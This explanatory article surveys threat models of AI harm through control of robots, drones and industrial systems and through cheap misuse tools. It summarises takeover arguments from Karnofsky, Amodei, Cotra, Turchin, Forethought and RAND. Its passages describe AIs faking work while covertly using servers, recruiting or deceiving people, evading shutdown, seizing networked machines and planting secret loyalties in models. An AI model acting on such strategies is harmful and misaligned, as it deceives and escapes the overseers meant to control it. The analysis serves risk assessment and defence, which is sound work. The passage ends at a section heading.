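# How AI could cause harm through control of machines and through cheap misuse tools

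## The two threat models and the terms they use

A threat model describes how a harm would come about, including who or what would cause it, by what means, and what stands in the way. Work on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often discusses two threat models. In one, an AI system with harmful aims does damage by controlling machines such as robots, drones, vehicles, and laboratory or industrial equipment. In the other, low-cost AI tools let more people act on their own harmful aims.

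Two invented cases illustrate the threat models. In one, a delivery company uses an AI system to schedule its few hundred pavement robots. The system starts pursuing a goal nobody gave it, locks the dispatchers out and steers the robots itself. In the other, someone with a grudge and no training in computing pays a small monthly fee for an AI tool and attempts a break-in that would once have taken a team of specialists.

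The scheduling system is an *agent*. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, uses the word for an AI system that uses tools and acts on its surroundings to pursue goals "with little to no human oversight". A program that reads the day's orders, writes a routing script, runs it and corrects the result qualifies, while a chatbot that answers a question about train times hardly does. The scheduling agent is also *misaligned*, which means that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend; the word implies neither malice nor consciousness. People face a *loss of control* once they can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop the agent. The report defines that term somewhat more strictly, requiring that systems be outside anyone's control with "no clear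 path to regaining control". If dispatchers regained control of a fleet within an hour by pulling out batteries, the incident would meet the looser definition but not the report's.

In the break-in, the tool does what its user wants. This is *misuse*, which means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If the country has hostile goals of its own, he calls that an autonomy risk. An equally capable country that simply follows instructions is like a country of mercenaries, and the worry is then about whoever hires them. Bengio and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, between malicious use and malfunctions, though their malfunctions include ordinary unreliability as well as loss of control.

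### From model output to physical effect

An AI model produces data, so it can move things only through a device that turns a computer's output into a physical effect. This conversion is called *actuation*. A *cyber-physical system* is a machine or plant whose physical behaviour depends on networked software, and *embodied AI* is an AI system that senses and acts through a robot, vehicle or drone. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) places such systems in the overlap between classical robots, many of which have a body but little autonomy, and software agents, which have autonomy but no body. The paper also describes the term as partly a marketing device.

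*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an embodied agent as working in a loop. The agent starts from the user's task, its history and stored memory, and raw sensor input. It builds a picture of its surroundings, reasons about it, forms a plan and issues an executable action. The action changes the robot's state and then the environment. The sensors read the changed environment and the loop starts again, so a small error in one round can grow over many.

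Suppose the agent in charge of the delivery fleet is about to send a robot into traffic. At first it produces only a *model output*, such as a line of code or a structured message. Developers can intervene at this stage by training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring how people use it. But as Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *From bits to atoms*, a text filter does not check whether an action is safe for a given machine in a given place. "Drive forward two metres" contains no harmful word, so a filter could pass it even if it sends the robot into traffic. Attackers can also get past the safeguards. In November 2025, the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers succeeded around half the time when they had ten attempts. Training the model to refuse is a weak safeguard against a misaligned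 AI, because its training has already gone wrong.

The output next becomes a *software command*. It passes through a programming interface, a library of robot skills or a motion planner, and through middleware, the software that carries messages between programs and hardware. At this step a company can verify who sent each command, hold risky commands for a person's approval, and check whether the robot can safely carry out the plan where it is. Feng and colleagues call that last check "action-feasibility alignment" and want it used alongside checks on language. An intruder who reaches the middleware can bypass the model and issue a false speed setting, and safeguards on the model can't prevent that.

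The command then reaches a *controller*, a computer that compares sensor readings with a target value (the set point) and works out what signal to send on. Some controllers repeat this in milliseconds. Engineers can build in fixed limits on speed, force or temperature, and can stop outsiders from changing the controller's program. For example, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, advises plant owners to leave the controller's key switch at "Run" unless somebody is programming it.

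The signal drives an *actuator*, which might turn a motor, open a valve or trip a breaker. Mechanical interlocks can block a dangerous movement at this point, regardless of the software's output. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites often add a safety instrumented system with its own sensors, logic and actuators. It brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset threshold. Designers traditionally kept this system physically separate from the main controls. Stouffer and colleagues note that some modern versions communicate with the main controls, which provides useful information but presumably reduces their separation.

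The *physical effect* comes last. Safeguards can still limit the damage at this point. Standards for robots that work beside people specify how much force and pressure a human body can take, fences keep bystanders away, and an operator can switch to manual control. But nobody can reverse a collision, and Feng and colleagues give this as their reason for treating recovery after a failure and prevention as separate requirements.

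Security engineers use the term defence in depth for an arrangement of several safeguards, each meant to hold if another fails. It works only to the extent that the safeguards are independent. An agent with administrator rights over the company's network may be able to switch off the command checks, speed limits and alarms together, but it cannot disable a hard-wired stop button. Some newer robots use models that turn camera images and spoken instructions directly into movements. The model's picture of the surroundings, its reasoning and its plan may then never appear in a form anyone can inspect, so safety depends more on the later steps.

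Liu and colleagues compared 58 records of attacks with 61 of defences, collected up to August 2026, and found that the defences clustered around actions and their execution. Middleware, networks and trust between robots had received much less attention, although a takeover of a delivery fleet would go through them. Liu and colleagues warn that these counts measure what researchers study, not how often attacks happen.

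An *industrial control system* applies the same sequence to a power station, a waterworks, a chemical plant or a factory. Some of these systems cover great distances and let a control centre watch and operate a pipeline or an electricity grid; others run a single site. Stouffer and colleagues describe how they began as isolated equipment with specialised hardware and private protocols, and how owners have since moved them onto standard computers and networks, with much less isolation from the outside world. The equipment commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 years or longer. Operators often cannot restart it without halting production, so security fixes may wait for an outage planned days or weeks ahead. (In this trade "loss of control" has an older and humbler sense: operators can no longer command their equipment, perhaps because a network has failed. No AI need be involved.)

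### Uplift, marginal risk and open weights

The cheap-tools threat needs different terms, because the question is how much the tool helps. *Uplift* is how much using AI increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. If 5 in 100 people complete a task with web search alone and 9 in 100 complete it with an AI tool as well, the uplift is four percentage points, or an 80 per cent increase. The two figures give very different impressions when reported separately. Many uplift studies recruit *novices*, people without training in the field tested, so an experienced chemist could be a novice in a virology trial.

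*Marginal risk* is the risk an AI tool adds beyond what existing means already allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) sets out six steps for assessing it:

1. Name the threat, including the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Establish how large the risk is without the AI.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the AI adds to the risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond.
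6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

In one of its examples, language models that anyone can download can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens. The same information is on the public internet, so accurate answers do not by themselves show any added risk.

An AI tool can provide substantial uplift but little marginal risk. It might make a beginner much better at writing fraudulent emails and still add little risk to society if spam filters catch the emails no matter who or what wrote them. Marginal risk also depends heavily on the baseline. Bengio and colleagues count existing AI models among the things a new model should be compared with. That is reasonable for judging a single release, but a long series of releases could each add very little risk while the total rose considerably.

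A developer's ability to limit misuse depends partly on who holds the model. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour, anyone can download, run and alter. (Open-source models come with more, such as code and training data, under terms that permit free use.) The developer cannot recall copies once they are in circulation and does not by default see how people use them. Users can also train the safety measures away. In the chain above, the safeguards on model output therefore become optional for the attacker, but an interlock on a valve still works. Even when the download is free, running a capable model may take expertise and expensive hardware.

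Many developers tie their safety policies to a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. These policies focus mainly on *catastrophic* harms, broadly meaning mass deaths or very large economic loss. Each assessment sets its own cutoff, so two assessments may use "catastrophic" for quite different numbers of deaths or amounts of loss.

### Whose aim, and by what route

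Most cases can be sorted by whether the harmful aim belongs to the AI or to a person, and by whether the damage comes through machines or through knowledge and software.

| | Damage through machines | Damage through knowledge and software |
|---|---|---|
| **The aim belongs to the AI** | An agent locks out a delivery company's dispatchers and steers its robots | An agent corrupts a bank's payment software in pursuit of an aim nobody gave it |
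| **The aim belongs to a person** | A user has an agent draw a hateful symbol with a robot arm | An untrained person buys an AI tool and attempts an expert's break-in |

The threat from machines under AI control is in the top left cell, and the threat from cheap tools takes up the whole bottom row. The robot arm is a real case. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) describes how researchers connected GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to an arm and asked it to draw a Nazi flag on a whiteboard, which it did. The harm was small and the researchers ran the task only once, but the model did use a physical machine to carry out a person's aim. In the bottom right cell, underground marketplaces already sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill needed for an attack, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release carried by AAP.

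Some cases fit less neatly. In another task, the same researchers asked the arm to wipe a bare computer memory module with a wet tissue. Nobody wanted to ruin the module, and the table doesn't cover accidents like this. Perlo and colleagues likewise separate accidental harm from purposeful harm. In a different kind of case, someone puts up a sign that a passing robot mistakes for an order. The robot's own software produces the dangerous movement, but the aim belongs to whoever wrote the sign. The same is true of an attacker who plants a hidden trigger in a robot's training data months beforehand. A bystander could mistake either attack for a machine turning on people.

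A cheap autonomous drone belongs to both threats. For a person who buys one to hurt somebody, the built-in piloting replaces a skill he would otherwise have to learn or hire, just as the AI tool does for the untrained intruder. If the drone takes orders over a network, a misaligned agent could also seize it, and a low price puts more such drones within the agent's reach. AI-controlled drones designed to kill already exist. The two threats need different remedies because rules on who may buy a drone don't stop an agent from hijacking those already sold, and a hostile owner can still misuse a drone with a well-secured command link.

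The same four limits apply to both threats: physical reach, skill, money and willing helpers. An AI has no body, but Amodei points out that it could operate existing robots and laboratory equipment, and that people already carry out work for others they have never met. Even so, the speed of physical processes may slow it down. A person has a body but may lack the expertise, money or accomplices. An AI tool might supply the expertise but still leave that person without enough materials or hands-on skill. Assessing either threat therefore means working out which of these limits AI removes and which remain.

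## Whether an AI with harmful aims would need machines of its own

Physical reach is usually the first limit that people raise against the idea of a hostile AI. Their objection runs roughly like this:

1. Overpowering people takes physical force, such as guarding a building or firing a weapon.
2. An AI is software on somebody else's computers and has no limbs.
3. An AI therefore can't overpower people, and if it causes trouble its owners can unplug it.

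Amodei fears that a country of geniuses in a datacentre could take over the world, and he calls its lack of a body "the best possible counterargument". It is hard to dispute that a takeover would require physical action. But an AI's lack of a body may not matter, because it could take over existing machines, pay or persuade people to act for it, be given control of machines by firms and governments, or design new machines. The machines available in 2026 suit some of these routes much better than others.

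### Unplugging a very large population

Holden Karnofsky answers the objection in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He leaves aside why AIs would attack people and asks only whether they could win. He assumes an AI that is no smarter than a person but can do anything a person could do remotely from a computer.

Karnofsky then estimates how many copies there might be, using figures based on a report by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra. If training the model takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second, the computers that trained it could supply 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or about 300 million years. A developer could use that to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. They would outnumber the US armed forces, including reserves, by more than 100 to 1, and would equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's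 working-age population. The copies could also earn money and rent computers to run more copies. Karnofsky concludes that a population with human-like skills, comparable in size to humanity and trying to disempower it, would threaten civilisation even without bodies. He compares it to a huge number of skilled people on another planet who attack only through the internet.

The estimate is rough, but even if it is ten times too high, there would still be tens of millions of copies. The assumption that the copies cooperate is weaker, and Karnofsky makes it at the outset without arguing for it. If AIs at rival companies wanted different things, some might help people against the others. He considers this a reasonable objection to many stories about AI, but answers that it fails if AIs in general have aims unlike people's and are willing to coordinate.

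Karnofsky also concedes that the off switch would be an obstacle for the AIs. They would need what he calls an "AI headquarters", property where they could run servers safely. Human allies could rent it in their own names, or the AIs could fake the work a company expected of them while using its servers for something else. He thinks limiting human-level AI to a few copies wouldn't remove the danger, because a single AI could break into enough of the unused computers to multiply.

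The AIs in Karnofsky's scenario have no bodies, so they act by recruiting allies, operating robots remotely and arranging for factories to build robots with hidden back doors. His argument from the AIs' numbers therefore depends on whether these methods would work.

### Taking over existing machines

Amodei's example of existing machinery is the self-driving car. The argument is that networked machines already move among people, and a capable AI could gain control of them and so act physically without a body of its own. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares add the premise that poor software holds today's robots back more than poor hardware does. If so, a sufficiently clever AI would supply the better software itself. They also point out that the longer such an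 AI takes to arrive, the more robots there will be for it to control.

Industrial robots are already plentiful. Factories had a record 5 million in operation in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed over 600,000 that year. China installed 354,000 of these, or 59 per cent, as Xinhua reported in *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). The United States was second with 38,400. The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, according to ABC Color's *Cinco millones de robots funcionan actualmente en fábricas de todo el mundo* (2026).

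But a typical industrial robot is an arm fixed in one place. An AI that seized the welding arms in a car plant could wreck the production line and injure anyone within reach. It couldn't send the arms to guard a power station, and the plant's owner could stop them by cutting the electricity. An AI could therefore use the 5 million robots for a lot of sabotage, but they would be of very little use for holding territory.

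Humanoid robots would be more useful for that, but there are far fewer of them. *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* is a 2026 conversation in the magazine *Asterisk* between Cotra, who now works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about sidewalk robots and self-driving cars. Cotra understands that manufacturers are producing thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids, and she describes them as "not very useful right now". Digital Watch's *Robotics industry sets out key trends for 2026* likewise describes pressure to show that humanoids are efficient in real workplaces.

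Cotra and Lee disagree about the cause. Cotra leans towards blaming the robots' "brains", as Yudkowsky and Soares do. If she is right, the existing bodies would be valuable to a more capable AI. Lee blames the bodies more. A human hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely. Robots can dance, which is hard for people, but they struggle to pick something up without crushing it. Engineers may find a way round this, much as makers of self-driving cars added radar and laser sensors to make up for cameras that see less well than eyes. Cotra wants to learn more about the physical limits.

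Lee also raises the problem of upkeep, which better software would not solve. He contrasts the human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. An AI that stole a fleet of such machines would need charging points, spare parts and mechanics, and the owners would notice the theft as soon as the robots misbehaved. Seizing machines looks plausible for a short, destructive act, but with the robots of 2026 it looks like a poor way to stay in power.

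### Paying or persuading people

An AI could use people instead of machines for physical work. People have good hands, and their injuries heal. Amodei notes that AIs could manipulate large numbers of people or "simply pay" them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an AI on a server to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. People will act for someone they can't see if they are paid, threatened, deceived or persuaded. An AI with internet access can do any of these, so it can get physical work done wherever it finds a suitable person. At least one online marketplace already lets AI agents hire people.

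Yudkowsky and Soares give some early examples of AI influencing what people do. Language models planned an interactive storytelling event and invited people to it. Another model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist, without trying to. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model prone to flattery, users demanded it back in numbers that surprised some of the company's researchers. These cases show that a model's text can move people, but they are weak evidence that an AI could recruit people for serious harm, because going to a parade is easy and legal, and nobody had to keep it secret.

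Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any person, might need only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab". Their claim depends mostly on the AI being superintelligent, because it would have to devise something so powerful, and so easy to make, that two people could carry out the work. Someone who doubts that intelligence alone can do this will think the AI would need a much larger workforce.

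Cotra describes a middle case in which a thousand unskilled people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, similarly says that superintelligences might coach unskilled workers through construction tasks by phone. Lee agrees that a society run this way could become technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace people, though he doubts that people would put up with it. He also thinks a thousand people would be far too few and suggests tens of millions. A mine in Chile needs someone on site, and someone else has to climb a telephone pole in another place. Even if machines did 99 per cent of each job, people would still be needed all over the world to do the remaining 1 per cent.

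Human help is more valuable to an AI because humanoid robots are in a poor state. Based on the 2026 figures, recruiting people looks like a better option for the AI than stealing robots, at least for small operations. With human helpers, the number and dexterity of robots hardly matter, and the helpers see to their own food and rest. The difficulty is secrecy, because any helper might talk and the risk grows with each one recruited, although a helper who sees only an innocent-looking part of a plan has little to report.

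### Receiving machines from firms and governments

An AI with harmful aims may not have to steal machines or recruit people. Karnofsky expects people to put AIs to work throughout the economy because it is profitable, perhaps giving them direct control of large numbers of robots and weapons. If the AIs have harmful aims but behave well in the meantime, their owners will largely arm them. Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that companies might hand over fleets of robots "while congratulating themselves on their boldness".

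Governments are moving in this direction. China's plan for 2026–2030 makes robotics central to its industry and directs AI research towards physical uses, according to the International Federation of Robotics in *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). Chinese factories already have around 2 million robots. Secrecy matters less here because people want these factories, so nobody needs to hide them, and buyers pay for the machines and supply them with electricity and repairs. The demand for robots doesn't show that AI agents will control them, and an ordinary factory robot follows a narrow program.

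Military machines could be dangerous in far smaller numbers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the research organisation Forethought, considers how one person or a small group could use them to seize a state. A coup today requires soldiers to cooperate, and their refusal has often protected governments. Machines that fully replaced soldiers could obey one person, so Forethought concludes that automation could remove the need for human supporters. A plotter wouldn't need to automate a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. A battalion usually has between a few hundred and a thousand soldiers, so the force might number in the thousands. Manufacturers already make humanoid robots in such numbers, but current models couldn't take a presidential palace.

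Forethought describes four ways to get control of such a force:

- A head of state or officer could press for machines that put his orders above the law, perhaps during a crisis that cut testing short.
- The head of an AI company could build in a secret loyalty. One generation of models could pass it on to the next until it reached military systems.
- Someone with far better hacking tools than everyone else could seize machines already in service. If one company's AI had designed most of them, a few shared flaws might open the majority.
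- A group could secretly build its own force, with automated labour in place of workers who might report it.

All but the last of these require armed forces to have deployed autonomous machines first, and all of them assume AI far beyond today's. Amodei noted in 2026 that most weapons then in use in Ukraine were not fully autonomous. Forethought cites an estimate of about $18 an hour to run a humanoid robot, which could fall below $1 with mass production. The estimate covers only cost, not whether the robot can do the job.

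Forethought's main cases count as misuse because a person has the harmful aim. The study also covers a plotter who doesn't know that his AI is misaligned. His coup might succeed until the machines took power from him. The AI would then have gained an army without hacking anything or persuading any soldiers.

Amodei worries that autonomous weapons could leave too few "fingers on the button" and wants more oversight of them. Forethought proposes that no single person should command enough machines for a coup and that armies should buy AI from several independent suppliers. These rules would also obstruct a misaligned AI that relied on one commander or on flaws in one supplier's systems. Some people expect governments to protect themselves anyway. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay *A history of the future 2025 2040*, one participant suggested that AI companies with robot forces would effectively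 replace the US government. The reply was that politicians are good at recognising threats to their power, and that there is one government but several competing companies. Those advantages would help a government against a company, but not much against a plot by its own head of state.

### The AI's dependence on its maintainers

An AI that wins power still has to keep its computers running. Alexey Turchin, who writes on threats to human survival, makes this his main point in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*. An AI needs a constant supply of electricity, which people currently provide. If it killed them before robots could take over their work, it would shut down. An AI that wants to rule a world without people must therefore build robotic infrastructure first. The research institute RAND similarly lists the ability to survive without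 human maintainers as one of four requirements for an AI to cause human extinction.

Cotra treats meeting this requirement as a milestone in *Self-sufficient AI*, a January 2026 post on her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She defines a self-sufficient population of AIs as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Its robots would have to repair power stations and buildings, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and eventually find new materials as old sources ran out.

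Present machines are nowhere near this. In another post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra observes that without people, output would fall by 100 per cent in every major sector of the economy. Tractors and combine harvesters let a farmer produce far more, but without farmers they would stand idle. She guesses that tens of millions of people currently sustain the world's AI systems. The world's 5 million industrial robots are far too few to replace them, even if a fixed arm could do everything a person can.

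Robots wear out. The federation's figures imply that factories installed over 600,000 in 2025 while the number in operation rose by roughly 400,000, so perhaps a third of the new robots replaced old ones. A population of AIs without people would have to keep replacing robots as well as maintain its power supply.

Lee sees lost knowledge as another obstacle. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart chip production if everyone in the industry vanished and left only the machines and textbooks. Thousands of specialists know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AIs on much of this knowledge, because automating the work is profitable, and that more capable AIs could learn the rest by reading and experimenting.

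Turchin's argument gives an AI a reason to spare people only if the AI cares about its own survival and sees the danger. Turchin accepts that an AI without robots could kill everyone and itself. Amodei imagines AIs that might do something similar, such as one that decides it is playing a video game where the goal is to defeat all the other players.

An AI might also gamble by attacking before it has a chip factory, expecting to rebuild one later. Existing stocks of fuel and chips would last longer with nobody else using them. In the smallest version of this scenario, an AI running on one chip and a solar panel uses two robots to scavenge parts for more copies. It could keep running if the electricity grid failed, but its robots would still need the dexterity that Lee finds missing.

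The argument also doesn't rule out a takeover that leaves people alive. Turchin says an AI with no robots of its own could gain sole control by "enslaving" people, and Cotra also thinks AIs could hold power while people did key physical jobs. The maintenance problem makes extinction harder to achieve, but it may make coerced labour more attractive.

### Designing new machines

An AI that can't rely on people or on today's robots could try to develop better ones. Amodei expects that AIs could speed up robotics research or build a robot fleet. The AIs he describes think 10 to 100 times as fast as people, but physical tests of parts such as motors would still take time.

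Turchin explains why many writers have preferred nanotechnology, here meaning microscopic machines that copy themselves. It could grow quickly and out of sight, work without people and give the AI a better computer to run on. But he notes that many readers think nanotechnology and superintelligence are each unlikely, and the two together even less likely. He therefore sketches a scenario without either, in which an AI takes over one country through people it controls and builds ordinary robots there, which then build more robots. He guesses that this might take around a year and that chip factories would be the main difficulty. The AI would attack the rest of the world only after that.

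The plan requires the robot economy to stay hidden, because other countries would attack it before it was ready if they discovered it. But it must also grow to roughly the size of the world economy, which Turchin admits could be difficult to hide, even underground. The secret build-out Forethought describes faces a milder form of this problem, because a coup in one country needs far less equipment than replacing humanity.

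A year would also be very fast for today's industry. If installations rise steadily to the federation's forecast for 2029, the world will have fewer than 8 million industrial robots by the end of that year, even if factories scrap none. Lee expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a humanoid prototype with all the necessary abilities and a fleet of 100 million or a billion. As a warning, he points to a small sidewalk delivery robot that seemed to work well when he saw it six years earlier and needed no major hardware breakthrough, yet still isn't everywhere. These figures mean that no existing trend supports Turchin's one-year timeline. They don't refute it, though, because they describe people building robots for profit, and his timeline assumes that robots build robots.

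Lee also suggests that robots with the human body's abilities might need a radically different technology. Engineers have built aeroplanes that outdo birds in some respects, but are nowhere close to building a bird that can land on a branch. Cotra thinks AIs might skip conventional robots and develop small, partly biological machines instead. Lee doesn't rule this out, but he thinks it could plausibly take decades.

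Their forecasts differ accordingly. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population could exist within five years and probably will within ten. Lee's median forecast is 50 years. He sees less than a 10 per cent chance of it happening in the next 20 years and a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens. They largely agree about what to watch. Lee would revise his view if humanoid robots became cheaper, more numerous and easier to repair faster than he expects. He adds that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands might still do most jobs if someone fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs. Cotra wants to see graphs of humanoid production and of how well robotic hands work. She also wants someone to map the whole chain that produces and powers AI and count the people it still needs. If that number fell to thousands or hundreds, a few defectors or coerced workers could be enough to keep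 a hostile AI running.

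## Scenario studies of how much physical control a catastrophe would take

Researchers can't test an AI takeover by experiment, so they study hypothetical scenarios. A scenario study starts from an outcome such as human extinction, sets out a sequence of events that could lead to it, and asks what each event would require. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) divides the sequence into a hazard, an event and a consequence. In one hypothetical example of sudden loss of control, the hazard is a superintelligent AI, the event is that it creates biological weapons and builds drones, and the consequence is extinction. This brief description of the event leaves out most of the difficulty, because building drones takes factories, materials and time. The paper also notes that people who discuss sudden loss of control tend to concentrate on preventing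 or aligning a superintelligence, and give less attention to concrete scenarios.

A scenario study can show that a route to catastrophe exists, if every step is compatible with physics and with what people or machines could build, but it can't show that the route is probable. A route with four independent steps has about a 6 per cent chance of succeeding if each step has a 50 per cent chance, and a 1 in 10,000 chance if each step has a 10 per cent chance, yet the scenario would read the same in both cases. A negative finding is also limited, since it covers only the routes that somebody thought of. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns that evidence for one step doesn't support a whole pathway, and calls for a separate argument for each step, including the failure of rescue and recovery.

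### Three ways to kill everyone

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, May 2025) tests the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. Michael Vermeer, who led the three-person team, explains the hypothesis in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team asked whether an AI could cause extinction and left aside whether it would try. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, so a war that killed billions but left a few thousand people able to rebuild the population would have been consistent with the hypothesis.

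For the nuclear case, the team assumed an AI could launch all the warheads held by the nine nuclear-armed countries, more than 12,000 in total. Some people would most likely survive. The explosions couldn't reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. Even if the AI aimed at the areas with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

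A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. For only a few thousand to be left, fewer than one person in a million could survive. Vermeer's team nevertheless thought that a combination of pathogens could probably kill close to 100 per cent of people, and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. The main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off, because the AI would have to reach and kill them after the pandemic had killed the people who ran its power stations.

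Ordinary climate change would not be enough to make the whole Earth uninhabitable, because people could move as far as the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases that are far more potent than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. The team calculated that a few hundred megatons of these gases would leave nowhere habitable. That is less than the mass of plastic the world makes in a year, so the quantity sounds attainable, but making it secretly would take a chemical industry on something like the scale of the plastics industry, or a smaller one that nobody noticed for many years.

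The study's findings, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), are less reassuring than its hypothesis. The team found "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. They could not determine whether the pathogen scenario was a likely extinction risk and would not rule it out. They called the gases "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though they couldn't say what an AI would contribute. They added that an attacker might combine methods, so no single method would have to kill almost everybody, and that the survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next disaster.

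Vermeer's team listed four things an AI would need, and concluded that it would fail without all of them:

1. It would have to have extinction as its objective.
2. It would have to control the key physical systems, such as launch systems or chemical plants.
3. It would have to persuade or deceive people into helping, and hide its actions for long enough.
4. It would have to keep running without human maintainers. (One sceptic in *Why They Disagree* (2025), a paper that maps arguments about AI risk, thinks powerful AI will arrive before it can do this.)

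The cases differ greatly in how much physical control they require. An AI might start a nuclear war with no machines of its own, by deceiving the officials in charge or breaking into the systems that control the weapons. To make and spread pathogens, it would need human helpers or robots capable of many kinds of work. To make the gases, it would need to control large chemical plants, probably for years.

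Vermeer still doesn't think developers should stop. In Scientific American he argues that people care a great deal about the benefits of AI and shouldn't give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the potent gases and improve pandemic monitoring, which would also protect against catastrophes caused by people. He supports AI safety research too, partly because it would reduce smaller, more certain harms.

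### Whether an AI would have to kill everyone at once

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on threats to human survival, replied that Vermeer's team had set the wrong test. It argued that conquerors seldom kill everyone, and gave the example of the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population of 9 million, and led the Netherlands to surrender. An AI would likewise need only enough force to end resistance, and might need less if it could manipulate people's beliefs or pay them to work for it. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any method and over any length of time. The Observatory also saw no reason why an advanced AI would restrict itself to the three methods that RAND studied.

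The reply is convincing about survivors. Humanity survives the nuclear and pathogen cases because some people escape and rebuild, and an AI with lasting control could prevent that. Such an AI also wouldn't need to hide its chemical plants. If it forced people to work for it, it wouldn't need to run without human maintainers until near the end.

But taking control is the hardest part. An AI would need physical systems, helpers or successful deception to do it, and would have to avoid detection beforehand. Rotterdam is also a poor guide to how much force this takes. The bombing came after four days of invasion by a large army, and the Dutch surrendered because their other cities could be bombed too. An AI without comparable force behind it might kill far more than 0.01 per cent of a population and still meet resistance. The occupation lasted five years, and foreign armies helped end it. An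 AI that ruled the whole world would face no foreign army, though it would have to hold every country at once.

RAND and the Observatory partly address different outcomes. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over its future and has no realistic way to regain it. Vermeer's team tested only for extinction, so their findings provide very little evidence about disempowerment. To study that, they would have had to ask how many machines or obedient people it takes to stop everyone else from organising, and for how long.

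### Hijacked robots as insiders

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), published a few months later, considers what could happen if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, arrives when millions of robots, cars and drones are already at work. It covers machines that people have bought and let into their homes, offices and ports, but not robots that a hostile country builds for its own army. Like a disloyal employee, a hijacked robot is already inside the building, and nobody is surprised to see it there.

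They set three kinds of attacker against four levels of damage:

| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Individuals** | Stalking and extortion | Single or occasional assaults | A mass-casualty event | None listed |
| **Organised groups** | Stalking or threatening opponents | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty events |
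| **Hostile states** | Stalking or threatening leaders, staff and their families | A continuing campaign of violence | An insurgency | General warfare |

All the attackers in the table are people. In the text, Vermeer and colleagues say that a misaligned AGI, like a hostile state, could coordinate attacks on a large scale. They don't estimate how many robots it would take to get from one column to the next, so the table ranks the threats but doesn't show how much control each would need.

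Their most detailed example is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, in which hijacked machines strike fuel stores with explosives while others delay the emergency services. Explosions, fire or chemicals would endanger the million people who live or work nearby, and the attack would disrupt a third of US container shipping capacity. Repairs might take longer if robots had already replaced many of the people who knew how to do them. This would be a disaster for the region and its trade, but far smaller than the extinction cases. Hacking alone would not be enough, because someone or something would have to supply the explosives.

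Vermeer and colleagues worry more about general-purpose robots than specialised ones because a hijacker can use whatever abilities a machine already has. A hijacker can't do much with a robot vacuum cleaner, but a humanoid that can climb stairs, open doors and use tools could do almost anything a human intruder could. The worst combination would be mobility, skilled hands and enough onboard computing power to run AGI. This combination hardly exists in 2026, because humanoids are still few and clumsy.

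### The proposed rules and their price

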